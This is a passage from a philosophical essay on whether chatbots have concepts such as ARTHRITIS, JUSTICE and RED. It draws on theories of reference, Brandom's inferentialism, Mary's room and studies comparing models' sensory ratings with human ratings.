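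Their reply to the argument from deference is stronger. Kripke himself required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when they call the aardvark. Putnam had a similar condition. Millière and Buckner made this point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) and warned against making membership of a language community trivial.

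Mandelkern and Linzen accept that exposure to a community's words may not be enough to belong to it. They think membership is what matters, and that models at least look like members because they converse in ordinary ways. But they leave open whether a model can have the lightweight, implicit intention to use words as its community does, insisting only that models should not have to meet a higher standard than children. They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy could still write something false about Peano. The example shows that isolation need not prevent reference, but it leaves open whether intentions are necessary, since Izzy has a human brain and presumably has them.

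Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that the names they use still refer. He says that once people have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Something has to connect a speaker's future use to other people's past use only when the speaker first borrows the name. In people this is an intention, and Koch argues that a model's design can take its place, because engineers build models to keep using words as the training texts use them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch thinks that a model's design excludes them too.

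It doesn't exclude them completely. If a user asks a chatbot to name an aardvark and it suggests "Napoleon", it will go on using that name for the animal throughout the conversation. The design makes a model follow human usage, and humans sometimes give old names to new things. Something in the conversation must determine which Napoleon the chatbot is writing about, just as something must determine which bat Sita means.

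*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a different objection to Koch, which is that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. The article concludes that no chain of communication reaches the model, and that the model's words refer because its designers intended it to produce true answers. It compares the model to a thermostat, which has no intentions but displays a true temperature when it works as its designers intended. But the article holds that an accidental duplicate of a model, never trained on human writing, would produce no truths. So Koch and the article agree that the history of the words matters, but disagree about how that history reaches the model.

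Grindrod suggests that intentions may be needed to start a convention but not to follow one. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, and its consumers, who rely on information from the producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Models would be consumers of every name they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops that condition.

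According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, defends the still simpler idea that a model's words have meaning in the same way a copying device's output does. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, but reply that a model does not preserve its input in this way. They imagine a community that writes the same sentences as English speakers but means something different by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same words, so they conclude that it is not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same pages in both communities, and they accept that its copies have meaning. Twin Earth suggests a similar objection, since two speakers can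 be alike inside and still refer to different things. The real difference is that a model writes new sentences instead of reproducing whole ones as a photocopier does.

### Names that nobody has used before

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine whether new sentences can also inherit meaning. They start from the idea that a language model is a cultural technology like a library, which passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, even if no human has ever written it, and its words and grammatical structure both come from human texts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do something similar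 on a larger scale, because they were trained on intelligible text and reliably produce intelligible text.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no one had used it for him before, so it could not have inherited that reference from the training text. Some of the reference may still be borrowed, because the description uses ordinary words and Kripke allowed that a description can introduce a name.

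A second task makes borrowing less plausible. The model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name some of its parts and use those names to describe it. If the model draws a house and calls the crooked chimney "Pell", no earlier speaker could have referred to that chimney, because it didn't exist yet. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this without testing it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might still give such a name its reference. They doubt it is the raters who gave feedback during training, because they expect that models without such feedback could do the task too. It could be the developers, but then the same network would write meaningfully if one team built it as a chatbot and not if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences. It could be the user who wrote the prompt, but a random process might produce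 the same prompt. They consider the reader the most promising option, although a reader can also find words in windblown sand. These replies depend on the judgement that the new name would still refer in these odd situations. A sceptic may not share that judgement, and Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that one could deny that the new names refer.

They prefer the explanation that the model intends "Pell" to name the chimney, because it accounts simply for both what the model wrote and how it would answer further questions. Whether a good explanation is enough for real intentions depends on whether interpretationism is true. They also mention a more cautious explanation, that the model has some internal representation of the chimney but no intentions. On either explanation, the new name would depend on something the model itself contributes, whereas a library contributes nothing of its own.

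### From words that refer to a concept

Even if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model has the concepts they express. The books in a library refer to arthritis, but the library has no concept of it. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that copies single words at random from human texts. When it produces "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, as it would on a photocopy, but no one would credit the program with the concept SHAKESPEARE. They say explicitly that a system can produce meaningful text without understanding anything. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, defends only the claim that a model's words refer, not that the model itself refers to anything. So even if all these arguments succeed, they don't show that models have the concepts they use.

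Borrowing a concept seems to require both a connection to the thing it refers to and an ability to use the concept in thought. The library is connected to arthritis through its authors, but it can't use the concept ARTHRITIS in thought. Syntactic competence is not enough either. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), Koch points out that a competent speaker of English who makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" does not refer to a person who happens to have that name. The speaker can use the name grammatically but has no connection to the person.

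Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument does not show that language models lack the concepts they use, either. On their account, a speaker intends something by a word if a matching concept explains why the speaker used it. To show that a chatbot intends nothing by a word, one must first show that no matching concept explains its use of the word. Their argument can therefore support the conclusion that a chatbot's words are meaningless, but it can't be independent evidence that the chatbot lacks the concepts.

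Unlike a library, Burge's patient could think with the concept he had borrowed. He compared the pain in his wrists with the pain in his ankles, drew a wrong conclusion about his thigh, and changed his mind when the doctor corrected him. The chatbot can be tested for something similar. If it believes the user's anchor is a tattoo, it should ask about the needle and consider an infection. Once the user corrects it, it should drop those questions and ask about the ink in the pen. A chatbot that stopped saying "tattoo" but kept asking about needles would have changed its wording but not its inferences.

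Passing this test would be evidence that the chatbot can use TATTOO in thought, but not that it had borrowed the concept from other speakers. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether systems without minds or intentions can take part in linguistic practice. For ARTHRITIS, the answer depends on whether a disposition to match one's use of a word to other speakers' use is enough for deference, whatever produced it. If it is enough, a chatbot that follows expert usage and reasons with the result can have ARTHRITIS, just as the patient did. If deference also requires an intention that this disposition does not supply, the chatbot only conforms to what other people say, and its use of the word is performative. We can't use Burge's example to choose between these views, because the patient had both the disposition and the intention.

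## JUSTICE: a concept made of inferences and commitments

RASH and ARTHRITIS refer to things a doctor can examine, but justice can't be examined in that way. A child who saw a fine, a prison and a returned bicycle without knowing the reasons for them would not learn what justice is. Perhaps a thinker acquires JUSTICE by learning how it connects with other concepts. If so, a system that learns only from text may be at less of a disadvantage with JUSTICE than with RASH, because people write about those connections all the time.

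### A broken window

Suppose a school makes a pupil named Ana pay for a broken window. Someone who has the concept JUSTICE can draw inferences like these:

- Ana did not break the window, so she does not deserve a punishment for it.
- The school punished Ana although she did not deserve it, so it treated her unjustly.
- Ana and Ben broke the window together and only Ana had to pay, so the school treated her unfairly, and to that extent unjustly.
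- The school treated Ana unjustly, so it owes her a remedy, such as her money back.

These inferences link JUSTICE to DESERT, PUNISHMENT, FAIRNESS and REMEDY. Someone who used the word "justice" but concluded that the school should fine Ana again because she was innocent would not have our concept. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning is its role in such a network. Ned Block, a leading defender of the view, gave the example of *f = ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people can say little about what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it still have meaning.

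### Learning a role from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that language models can learn such roles from text. They were replying to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which they think wrongly assumes that meaning depends on reference. They point out that people understand "perpetual motion machine" even though none could exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, or intelligent ants that use a scent as a stamp, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

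Text carries information about these roles because people's concepts influence what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes them. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that measurements of a single dimension are sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many. Text might similarly be a partial record of human thought from which a learner can recover some of the original structure. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, did something comparable. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

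These comparisons make it plausible that a model could recover conceptual roles from text, but they don't show that any model has done so. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and say that researchers can't determine what a model means by its words from its training data or design, but have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Encouragingly, researchers have matched up word vectors learned from different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the system which words correspond. So the relations between words in a text seem to reflect something that speakers of different languages share.

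Rothschild (2025) argues in *Language and Thought* that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, and suggests that this is because language leaves out so much detail. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5. The sentence "the school punished the wrong pupil" includes what matters to justice and omits irrelevant details such as the colour of the curtains. In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

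### Do any two people share JUSTICE?

Suppose Ana's father thinks justice requires the school to punish whoever really broke the window, and her grandmother thinks an apology and help with the repair would be enough. If every inference contributes to a concept's meaning, they have different concepts. They would then not be disagreeing about justice, and each would acquire a new concept whenever they changed their mind about it. This problem, known as holism, threatens the distinction between content and conception, because everything a person believes about justice would become part of what they mean by it.

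One reply is that only some inferences count, such as the inference from innocence to not deserving punishment, but it is hard to say what makes those inferences special. Another reply is that people can share a concept to a greater or lesser degree. Piantadosi and Hill suggest something like this when they say that discovering water is H₂O enriched a concept that already had some meaning. On that view, a chatbot could share much, but not all, of our concept JUSTICE. Holism doesn't especially support people who deny that chatbots have concepts, because a standard that excludes the chatbot for any difference would also exclude the grandmother.

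Another objection is that roles may not determine what would make a thought true. If Ana is taller than Ben, then Ben is shorter than Ana, and if she is heavier, then he is lighter. The two inferences have the same form, so their form doesn't determine whether a thought is about height or weight. We could add that tall people can reach high shelves, but this helps only if SHELF and REACH already have their meanings. Millière and Buckner note that Block himself questioned whether a conceptual role is a concept's content or only helps to determine it.

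Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is one optional part of a conceptual role and matters for some words but not others. It seems to matter little for "justice". But whether the school treated Ana unjustly depends on whether she broke a window, so a thinker must be able to think about windows, or at least about Ana, to judge her case. The dispute about whether a text-only system can refer to rashes therefore also applies to JUSTICE, through the concepts connected to it.

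Block's version of the theory also required a role to connect what a thinker senses with what the thinker does. Millière and Buckner say that language models have neither senses nor behaviour in any straightforward way. A current model that can examine a photograph of the window and send Ana a refund comes closer. Whether that is enough depends on how closely its links to the world must resemble perception and action. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also argues that even theories that explain meaning through inference require some interaction with the world, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat".

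Millière and Buckner raise a deeper worry that the patterns a model learns may imitate inferential roles without having their normative force. A person who believes that Ana is innocent tends to conclude that she deserves no punishment, but also *ought* to conclude it, and makes a mistake by failing to.

### What the parrot lacks

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom put this "ought" at the centre of their account of concepts. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom imagines a parrot that says "That's red" exactly when a competent observer would. The parrot responds reliably to red things, just as iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting. But it doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured" or ruling out "green", so it doesn't know what it would be committing itself to by calling something red.

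A text-only chatbot is almost the reverse of the parrot. It can say what follows from Ana's innocence, but it has never seen a broken window. Brandom's account is a problem for the chatbot too, since he says that moves from claim to claim would be "empty" without any moves from the world into language. But this doesn't require every concept to have its own link to perception. Sellars allowed for theoretical concepts, which people can apply only by inference. JUSTICE could be such a concept, as long as speakers apply other concepts in the same language in direct response to the world.

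In Brandom's account, a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give the example of someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper. The speaker ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminium. Commitments also extend to actions. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but shows no inclination to grab a favourite toy and run, has not grasped what the sentence means.

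An entitlement is a right to make a claim, and a speaker can have one without being able to prove the claim. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) quotes Brandom's example of a red sky in the morning, which entitles a sailor to say that a storm is likely. A rising barometer may remove that entitlement. According to Linglib, a library of formal theories of language, a speaker can have a commitment without an entitlement, or the reverse. A parent who accuses the school of injustice because of a rumour is committed to the accusation but not entitled to it. A caretaker who saw Ben break the window alone and keeps quiet is entitled to say that Ana is innocent but has not committed himself to that claim.

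What a claim commits someone to also depends on what else they accept. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, gives Brandom's example of a red berry, whose colour suggests that it is ripe if it is a raspberry but unripe if it is a blackberry. Similarly, "Ana broke a school rule" supports punishing her if the rule was reasonable, but not if it banned left-handed pupils from the playground. A speaker can therefore have commitments they haven't noticed, which other people can point out.

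Being answerable for a claim means having to defend it with reasons when challenged, and to withdraw it if the reasons are not good enough. The other participants keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. In Brandom's view, commitment and entitlement are social statuses, and a speaker cannot acquire them just by feeling committed.

### Can a chatbot take on a commitment?

Suppose Ana's mother asks a chatbot whether the school acted justly, and the chatbot answers no. If it is committed to that answer, then when she asks for help with a letter, the letter should ask for Ana's money back. If she then finds a video of Ana throwing a ball through the window, the chatbot should withdraw the accusation and stop asking for the money. If she only asks "Are you sure?" several times, it should keep its answer. A chatbot that changed its answer in both cases would be responding to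 pressure, not to reasons.

Muhammad tried a small test of this kind in November 2025, asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude's first answer was that AI companions could give "genuine comfort" but also carried risks, and that regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The second answer described the risks more severely but kept the same conclusion, noting that governments regulate social media without banning it.

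Finally, Muhammad told Claude to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude said these findings would contradict the benefits it had described and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concluded that Claude was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise a view than at revising its own.

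This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Claude had no reason to believe that the studies existed, so "if the data showed this, a ban would be easier to defend" was a sensible answer. The test was also a single conversation with one model and had no human comparison, even though Muhammad accepts that people often forget what they said or gloss over changes of mind. A better test would give the chatbot real evidence against one of its claims and then check whether its later advice still relied on that claim.

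Such a test could show that a chatbot keeps and withdraws claims for good reasons, but not that it faces consequences when it is wrong. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, gives the example of a lawyer named Lee, who cited a case, *Matter of Bourguignon*, that an AI had invented. The court could hold Lee to account because she was a member of the bar, while the AI had no professional position to lose. The essay argues that an AI's sentence can still make a claim about the world and be false. Connecting the AI to a database of cases could help it catch such errors, but Lee would still have to answer for them.

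If the speaker is the thread of a conversation, as Chalmers suggests, further training doesn't make the speaker bear the consequences of its mistakes. Developers can use those mistakes to change the model, but the change comes too late for the speaker that made them and affects a network that will take part in other conversations. By contrast, a headteacher who apologises to Ana for punishing her is the same person who was wrong.

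### Philosophers who apply Brandom to language models

Sparrow and Flenady argue that this lack of responsibility prevents machines from asserting anything, since on Brandom's account, to assert something is to do something for which one is responsible. They conclude that a machine's outputs give us reasons to believe something only if people take responsibility for those outputs. They think machines can't be responsible because we can't make sense of a machine without an expressive face or body feeling remorse or deserving punishment. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but say that their argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

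The argument seems to require too much of a speaker. A nine-year-old can assert that Ben broke the window, although most people would not hold a nine-year-old fully responsible for their actions. Perhaps a speaker only needs to be answerable for what they say, which is less than full moral responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that Brandom treats assertions and other actions as commitments of the same kind, and that adults hold children to account as part of raising them to be responsible. But a person can have the concept WHALE without being a whale, so even if a chatbot can't deserve punishment, it doesn't follow that it lacks the concept DESERT.

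Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. Adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a claim and being responsible for it. Sambrotta thinks training only adjusts a model to statistical patterns, so its outputs are simulated assertions. He also doesn't think a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does, because in ordinary use no identifiable person stands behind its outputs. He rejects a comparison with toddlers who have partly learned to make assertions, because he thinks models respond to norms about which words go together, not to norms of inference.

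This last reason comes close to the redescription fallacy, since training a model on word patterns does not show that it responds only to word patterns. Sambrotta's better argument draws on the social part of Brandom's account. Even a model that drew every inference correctly might not count as a participant if nobody could hold it to its claims. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that, at present, models produce possible moves in a conversation and people decide what standing those moves have. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points to a practical danger of this arrangement. If a model states a claim more strongly than the evidence allows, readers may build further conclusions on it, although the model will never have to answer for the error.

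On the other side, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to argue that an AI system counts as a participant in reasoning if it can back up its own claims and ask others to back up theirs. He denies that the complexity of neural networks rules this out. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as an account of what models' words mean. They see an advantage in starting from the norms of language rather than mental states, because this lets them leave open whether models have minds. They suggest that models get their norms from human feedback, but acknowledge tensions between Brandom's theory and the way networks process language.

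The feedback reaches the language model through a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict which of two replies people prefer. It does so by minimising this quantity:

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))]

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* is the reply people preferred, *b* is the other reply and *r* is the score the reward model gives a reply. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is an average over many comparisons. L gets smaller as the gap between the scores of the preferred replies and the others grows in favour of the preferred ones. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score well, while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

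The formula records which reply people preferred but not why. A rater might prefer a reply about Ana because it reasons well about what people deserve, or because it is polite to her mother. Sambrotta could say that rating replies is not the same as holding a speaker to a claim. But children also learn partly from approval and disapproval that come without reasons, so the missing reasons don't show that a model can't learn norms from these preferences.

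Leighton defends a weaker requirement. He argues that a system can take part in linguistic practice if it responds to norms, even if it doesn't own them. A system responds to norms if it adjusts and repairs what it says so that the conversation can continue. It owns them if it treats its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. When a chatbot says that the capital of France is Paris, people can infer that Paris is in France, rule out Lyon as the capital and challenge the answer, and the chatbot can respond to the challenge. Leighton thinks models already take part in this way, although they are not responsible agents. He adds that theorists should impose stronger requirements only when these help explain something, not just to exclude models.

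Being open to correction can't be enough for having a concept if any correction counts. A spellchecker changes its behaviour when a user adds a word to its dictionary, but it doesn't have the concept that the word expresses. The weaker view is more plausible if it requires the system to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. The chatbot would do this if it changed its advice because of the video but not because Ana's mother kept asking. Leighton's conclusion is also about taking part in linguistic practice, so it needs a further premise to show that a model has JUSTICE.

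People who agree about everything a chatbot says and does in Ana's case can still disagree about whether it has the concept JUSTICE, because they disagree about what having it requires. It may require only the ability to draw the right inferences and revise them in response to reasons, or it may also require being a speaker whom others can rightly hold to its claims. On the first view, a chatbot that reliably passed such tests would have the concept, provided its other concepts had whatever connection to the world they need. On the second, its use of "justice" would remain performative, however well it reasoned, until it could owe someone a reason for what it claimed.

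## RED: a colour concept without sight

Text can teach a chatbot a lot about JUSTICE, but RED seems harder to learn that way. Parents teach the word by pointing at tomatoes and fire engines, and no definition seems able to replace the pointing. If any concept is out of reach for a system that has only read about the world, RED should be. Yet a medical chatbot often uses the word, for instance when someone reports red patches on both forearms.

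### Mary's black-and-white room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and lectures she learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths ripe tomatoes reflect and what happens in the brain of someone looking at one. Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Most people think that she then learns what it is like to see red. As Chalmers explains in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Jackson concluded that materialism is false, because Mary already knew all the physical facts and so must have learned a fact that is not physical.

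Many materialists reply that Mary gains a new concept, not a new fact. She could already think about the experience of red in scientific terms, and now she can think about the same experience in another way, just as a reader can think of one man both as Orwell and as Eric Blair. Materialists call her new concept a phenomenal concept, which only someone who has had a certain conscious experience could possess. Brian Loar held that such a concept is an ability to recognise a kind of experience when one has it, which people normally can't do with experiences they have never had. David Papineau also ties phenomenal concepts to past experience, and he contrasts this approach with that of older materialists, who thought that we pick out conscious states only by their causes and effects. Mary could have acquired those causal concepts without leaving her room.

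If "red" expresses a phenomenal concept, a text-only chatbot is worse off than Mary, who has at least seen grey.

### Did Mary already have RED?

In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Derek Ball argues that Mary had the concept all along. He starts from the principle that someone has a concept if they can use it in their thoughts. Burge's patient could do this with ARTHRITIS despite his mistake, and Ball thinks RED works the same way. People who call certain orange things red, but change their minds when others object, have RED with an inaccurate conception of it. Likewise, people who believe that nausea is a kind of pain still have PAIN.

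Mary can borrow RED as these people do. In her room she can believe, as people with normal sight can, that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red, or that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. So Ball concludes that Mary has the same concept as everyone else, and that leaving the room enriches only her conception of red, which then includes images and memories.

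A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" expresses two concepts. Mary has one, BOOK RED, in her room, and acquires the other, SEEN RED, when she sees the tomato. Ball argues that this reply has three problems.

The first is that Mary can say, after seeing red, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know," and this seems true. But if she lacked the concept SEEN RED in her room, she could not have wondered about what she now knows. Similarly, someone who used to wonder whether Orwell was married, but had never heard the name "Eric Blair", can't later say that they used to wonder whether Eric Blair was married, at least if we are reporting their thoughts in the terms in which they had them.

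A second drawback is that sighted people would need both concepts to share Mary's beliefs. Whenever they said that tomatoes look red, they could be expressing either of two thoughts, yet nobody notices having two sets of thoughts about red.

Mary would acquire a vast number of new beliefs when she left the room. One would be that what it is like to see red is not a number, though this would hardly surprise her.

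Ball accepts that his opponents could accommodate all of this without contradiction. He objects that they could then also say that the patient had a private concept of arthritis. But the difference between the two cases helps his opponents, because the doctor gave the patient the missing information in one sentence, whereas no sentence could tell Mary what red looks like. Ball needs another explanation of what she gains, and he leaves several open, such as an ability or an acquaintance with the experience that is not knowledge of any further fact.

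As a compromise, Chalmers suggested to Ball that Mary has RED in her room but doesn't fully possess it, because she depends on other speakers for it. In reply, Ball imagines Lonely Mary, who works out all of colour science without ever having belonged to a language community. She discovers that a certain brain state goes with some experience, and decides to use "Q" for what that experience is like. She has nobody to defer to, so in Ball's view she can't have acquired her concept by deference. Alter replies in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* that Jackson's argument needs only modest changes even if people can borrow concepts of colour experience. The dispute then turned to what it takes to master a concept rather than merely have it. Ball argues in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that philosophers can't defend phenomenal concepts by appealing to mastery either.

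Their disagreement matters less for chatbots than it does for materialism. If experience is necessary only for mastering RED, a chatbot that has never seen anything could still have the concept. But Ball's argument doesn't show that it does, because the argument relies on Mary being a thinker and an English speaker. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a lack of colour experience doesn't prevent a chatbot from having RED, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can defer to other speakers.

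### What people born blind know about colour

Many real people, like the imaginary Mary, have never seen a colour. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), describes an idea that goes back to John Locke. On this view, a blind person could learn that tomatoes are red as an arbitrary fact but would lack any deeper understanding of colour.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea and found something close to the opposite. Adults born blind were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought two bananas would probably be the same colour, and gave similar reasons. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects, knowing only what kind of thing each object was. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, concludes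 that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

In a related experiment that Inverse reported, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did about equally well on most of the tasks, but disagreed most about colour. So blind people can understand a great deal about how colour works without knowing what colour particular things are.

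According to a *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle. Saysani and colleagues (2021) asked blind people to rate colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and got answers similar to those of sighted people. Associations between colours and emotions don't seem to depend on normal colour vision either. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition make much the same associations as everyone else, whether they see a patch of colour or read a colour word.

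These results count heavily against Locke's idea, but not against phenomenal concepts. Loar could say that the blind participants used BOOK RED throughout, since none of the tasks required them to know what red looks like. Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people both represent the colours of objects in a region that handles language and general knowledge, but that blind people don't represent them in the visual cortex. This doesn't decide the matter, because one could say either that blind people have the same concept as sighted people without its connection to vision, or that they have only one of sighted people's two concepts.

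Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, but she went on to earn a degree and write several books. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she explained that she understood how scarlet could differ from crimson because an orange does not smell like a grapefruit. It would be strange to say that she didn't understand the word "red". But Keller understood colours by comparing them with smells, and a text-only chatbot has no sense of smell. Chalmers also points out that she had touch, taste and her bodily senses, and that she was not born deafblind.

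Another reason for caution about treating blind people as a model for chatbots is that the brains of people born blind have developed differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the part of their brain that usually handles vision responds to language. People born blind have also learned about the world through all their other senses. They show that sight isn't necessary for a rich understanding of colour, but we can't infer that no senses are necessary.

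### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Researchers can study the more extreme case with language models. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) began by asking whether someone who has never seen a rose or a stop sign could fully represent RED. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words, and compared the results with people's ratings from two earlier surveys. The version published in 2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, added Google's PaLM and Gemini.

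The surveys covered 18 features of each word. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience the thing by seeing or tasting it. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience it through actions of the hand or foot. The other seven, such as how pleasant the thing is and how easy it is to imagine, were not directly about either. Each model received much the same instructions as the human participants and rated the words four times.

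Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model agreed less closely in 16 of the 28 non-sensory comparisons, which covered four models and seven features. The same result appeared in only 4 of the 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of the 20 movement comparisons, and all six of those sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4.

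GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. In the 2023 version, GPT-3.5's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of 0.27 with human ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the words exactly as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship.) GPT-4 improved most on features closely connected with vision. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in its gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. This suggests that training on images helped, but does not prove it, because the models also differed in size and in other ways that their developers have not disclosed.

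Newer results make the role of images less clear, because a text-only model matched human sensory ratings more closely than some models that take images. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate how strongly they related 751 nouns to things like colour, taste, emotion and movement. On the sensory questions, the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with human ratings. They were still weak on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. Qwen 3 8B, a text-only model from Alibaba, scored 0.81 on the sensory questions, while a version of the same size that takes images scored 0.30. Google's small Gemma 3 4B, which also takes images, scored slightly below zero.

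It is hard to say whether the best models have caught up with people. The highest model average across all the questions was 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give two estimates of what two groups of people would reach, about 0.89 in the main text and about 0.78 in the appendix.

The models did much worse when nobody told them which features to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list whatever came to mind for a word, then sorted the answers into types. For abstract nouns, no model's mix of types had a correlation above 0.37 with people's in the main experiment, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. For concrete nouns, the best model reached 0.53. When asked, the models could usually report that a word had to do with the senses or feelings, but in their own lists they mentioned such features for different words than people did.

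### What the ratings measure

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, showed how easily a model can learn to give human-like ratings. They started with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated with human ratings at −0.08. After they trained it on people's ratings of some words, the similarity between how its ratings and people's ratings grouped other words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the similarity for English words, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also got better at rating movement.

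This training taught the model to predict people's answers but gave it no new sense. A blind person could also learn to predict the answers for "sunset" or "rainbow", so a high score isn't evidence that a model has experienced anything. A low score isn't good evidence that a model lacks a concept either, since GPT-4o mini presumably didn't acquire thousands of concepts by being trained on some numbers. If the ratings are evidence about anything in the model beyond its ability to predict answers, they are evidence about its conceptions.

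*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* examined colour more directly, by adapting tests that psychologists use to find out whether people imagine a scene as they read about it. The models, which took both text and images, were sensitive to the colour and shape that a sentence implied, but not to implied size or orientation. If a sentence about a ripe tomato makes a model favour a picture of a red one, the model has connected words with something in pictures. This is more than BOOK RED requires, but it resembles CLIP's matching of pictures with captions, which on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account was not enough to make CLIP's states about the world.

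Chalmers describes work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on text arranges colours in nearly the same way as one also trained on images. In both, red would be near orange and far from green. This fits what blind people know about colour, and it is better evidence than ratings are that text can convey how colours relate to one another. But it has a limit like the one that "taller" and "heavier" illustrated for JUSTICE. We can imagine someone for whom red and green things had swapped appearances but who agreed with everyone else about which colours were similar. We could not tell from the arrangement whether we were describing that person or someone who saw the colours in the usual way. A defender of phenomenal concepts will say that SEEN RED is about how red things look, which the arrangement leaves out.

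### Could anything think without senses?

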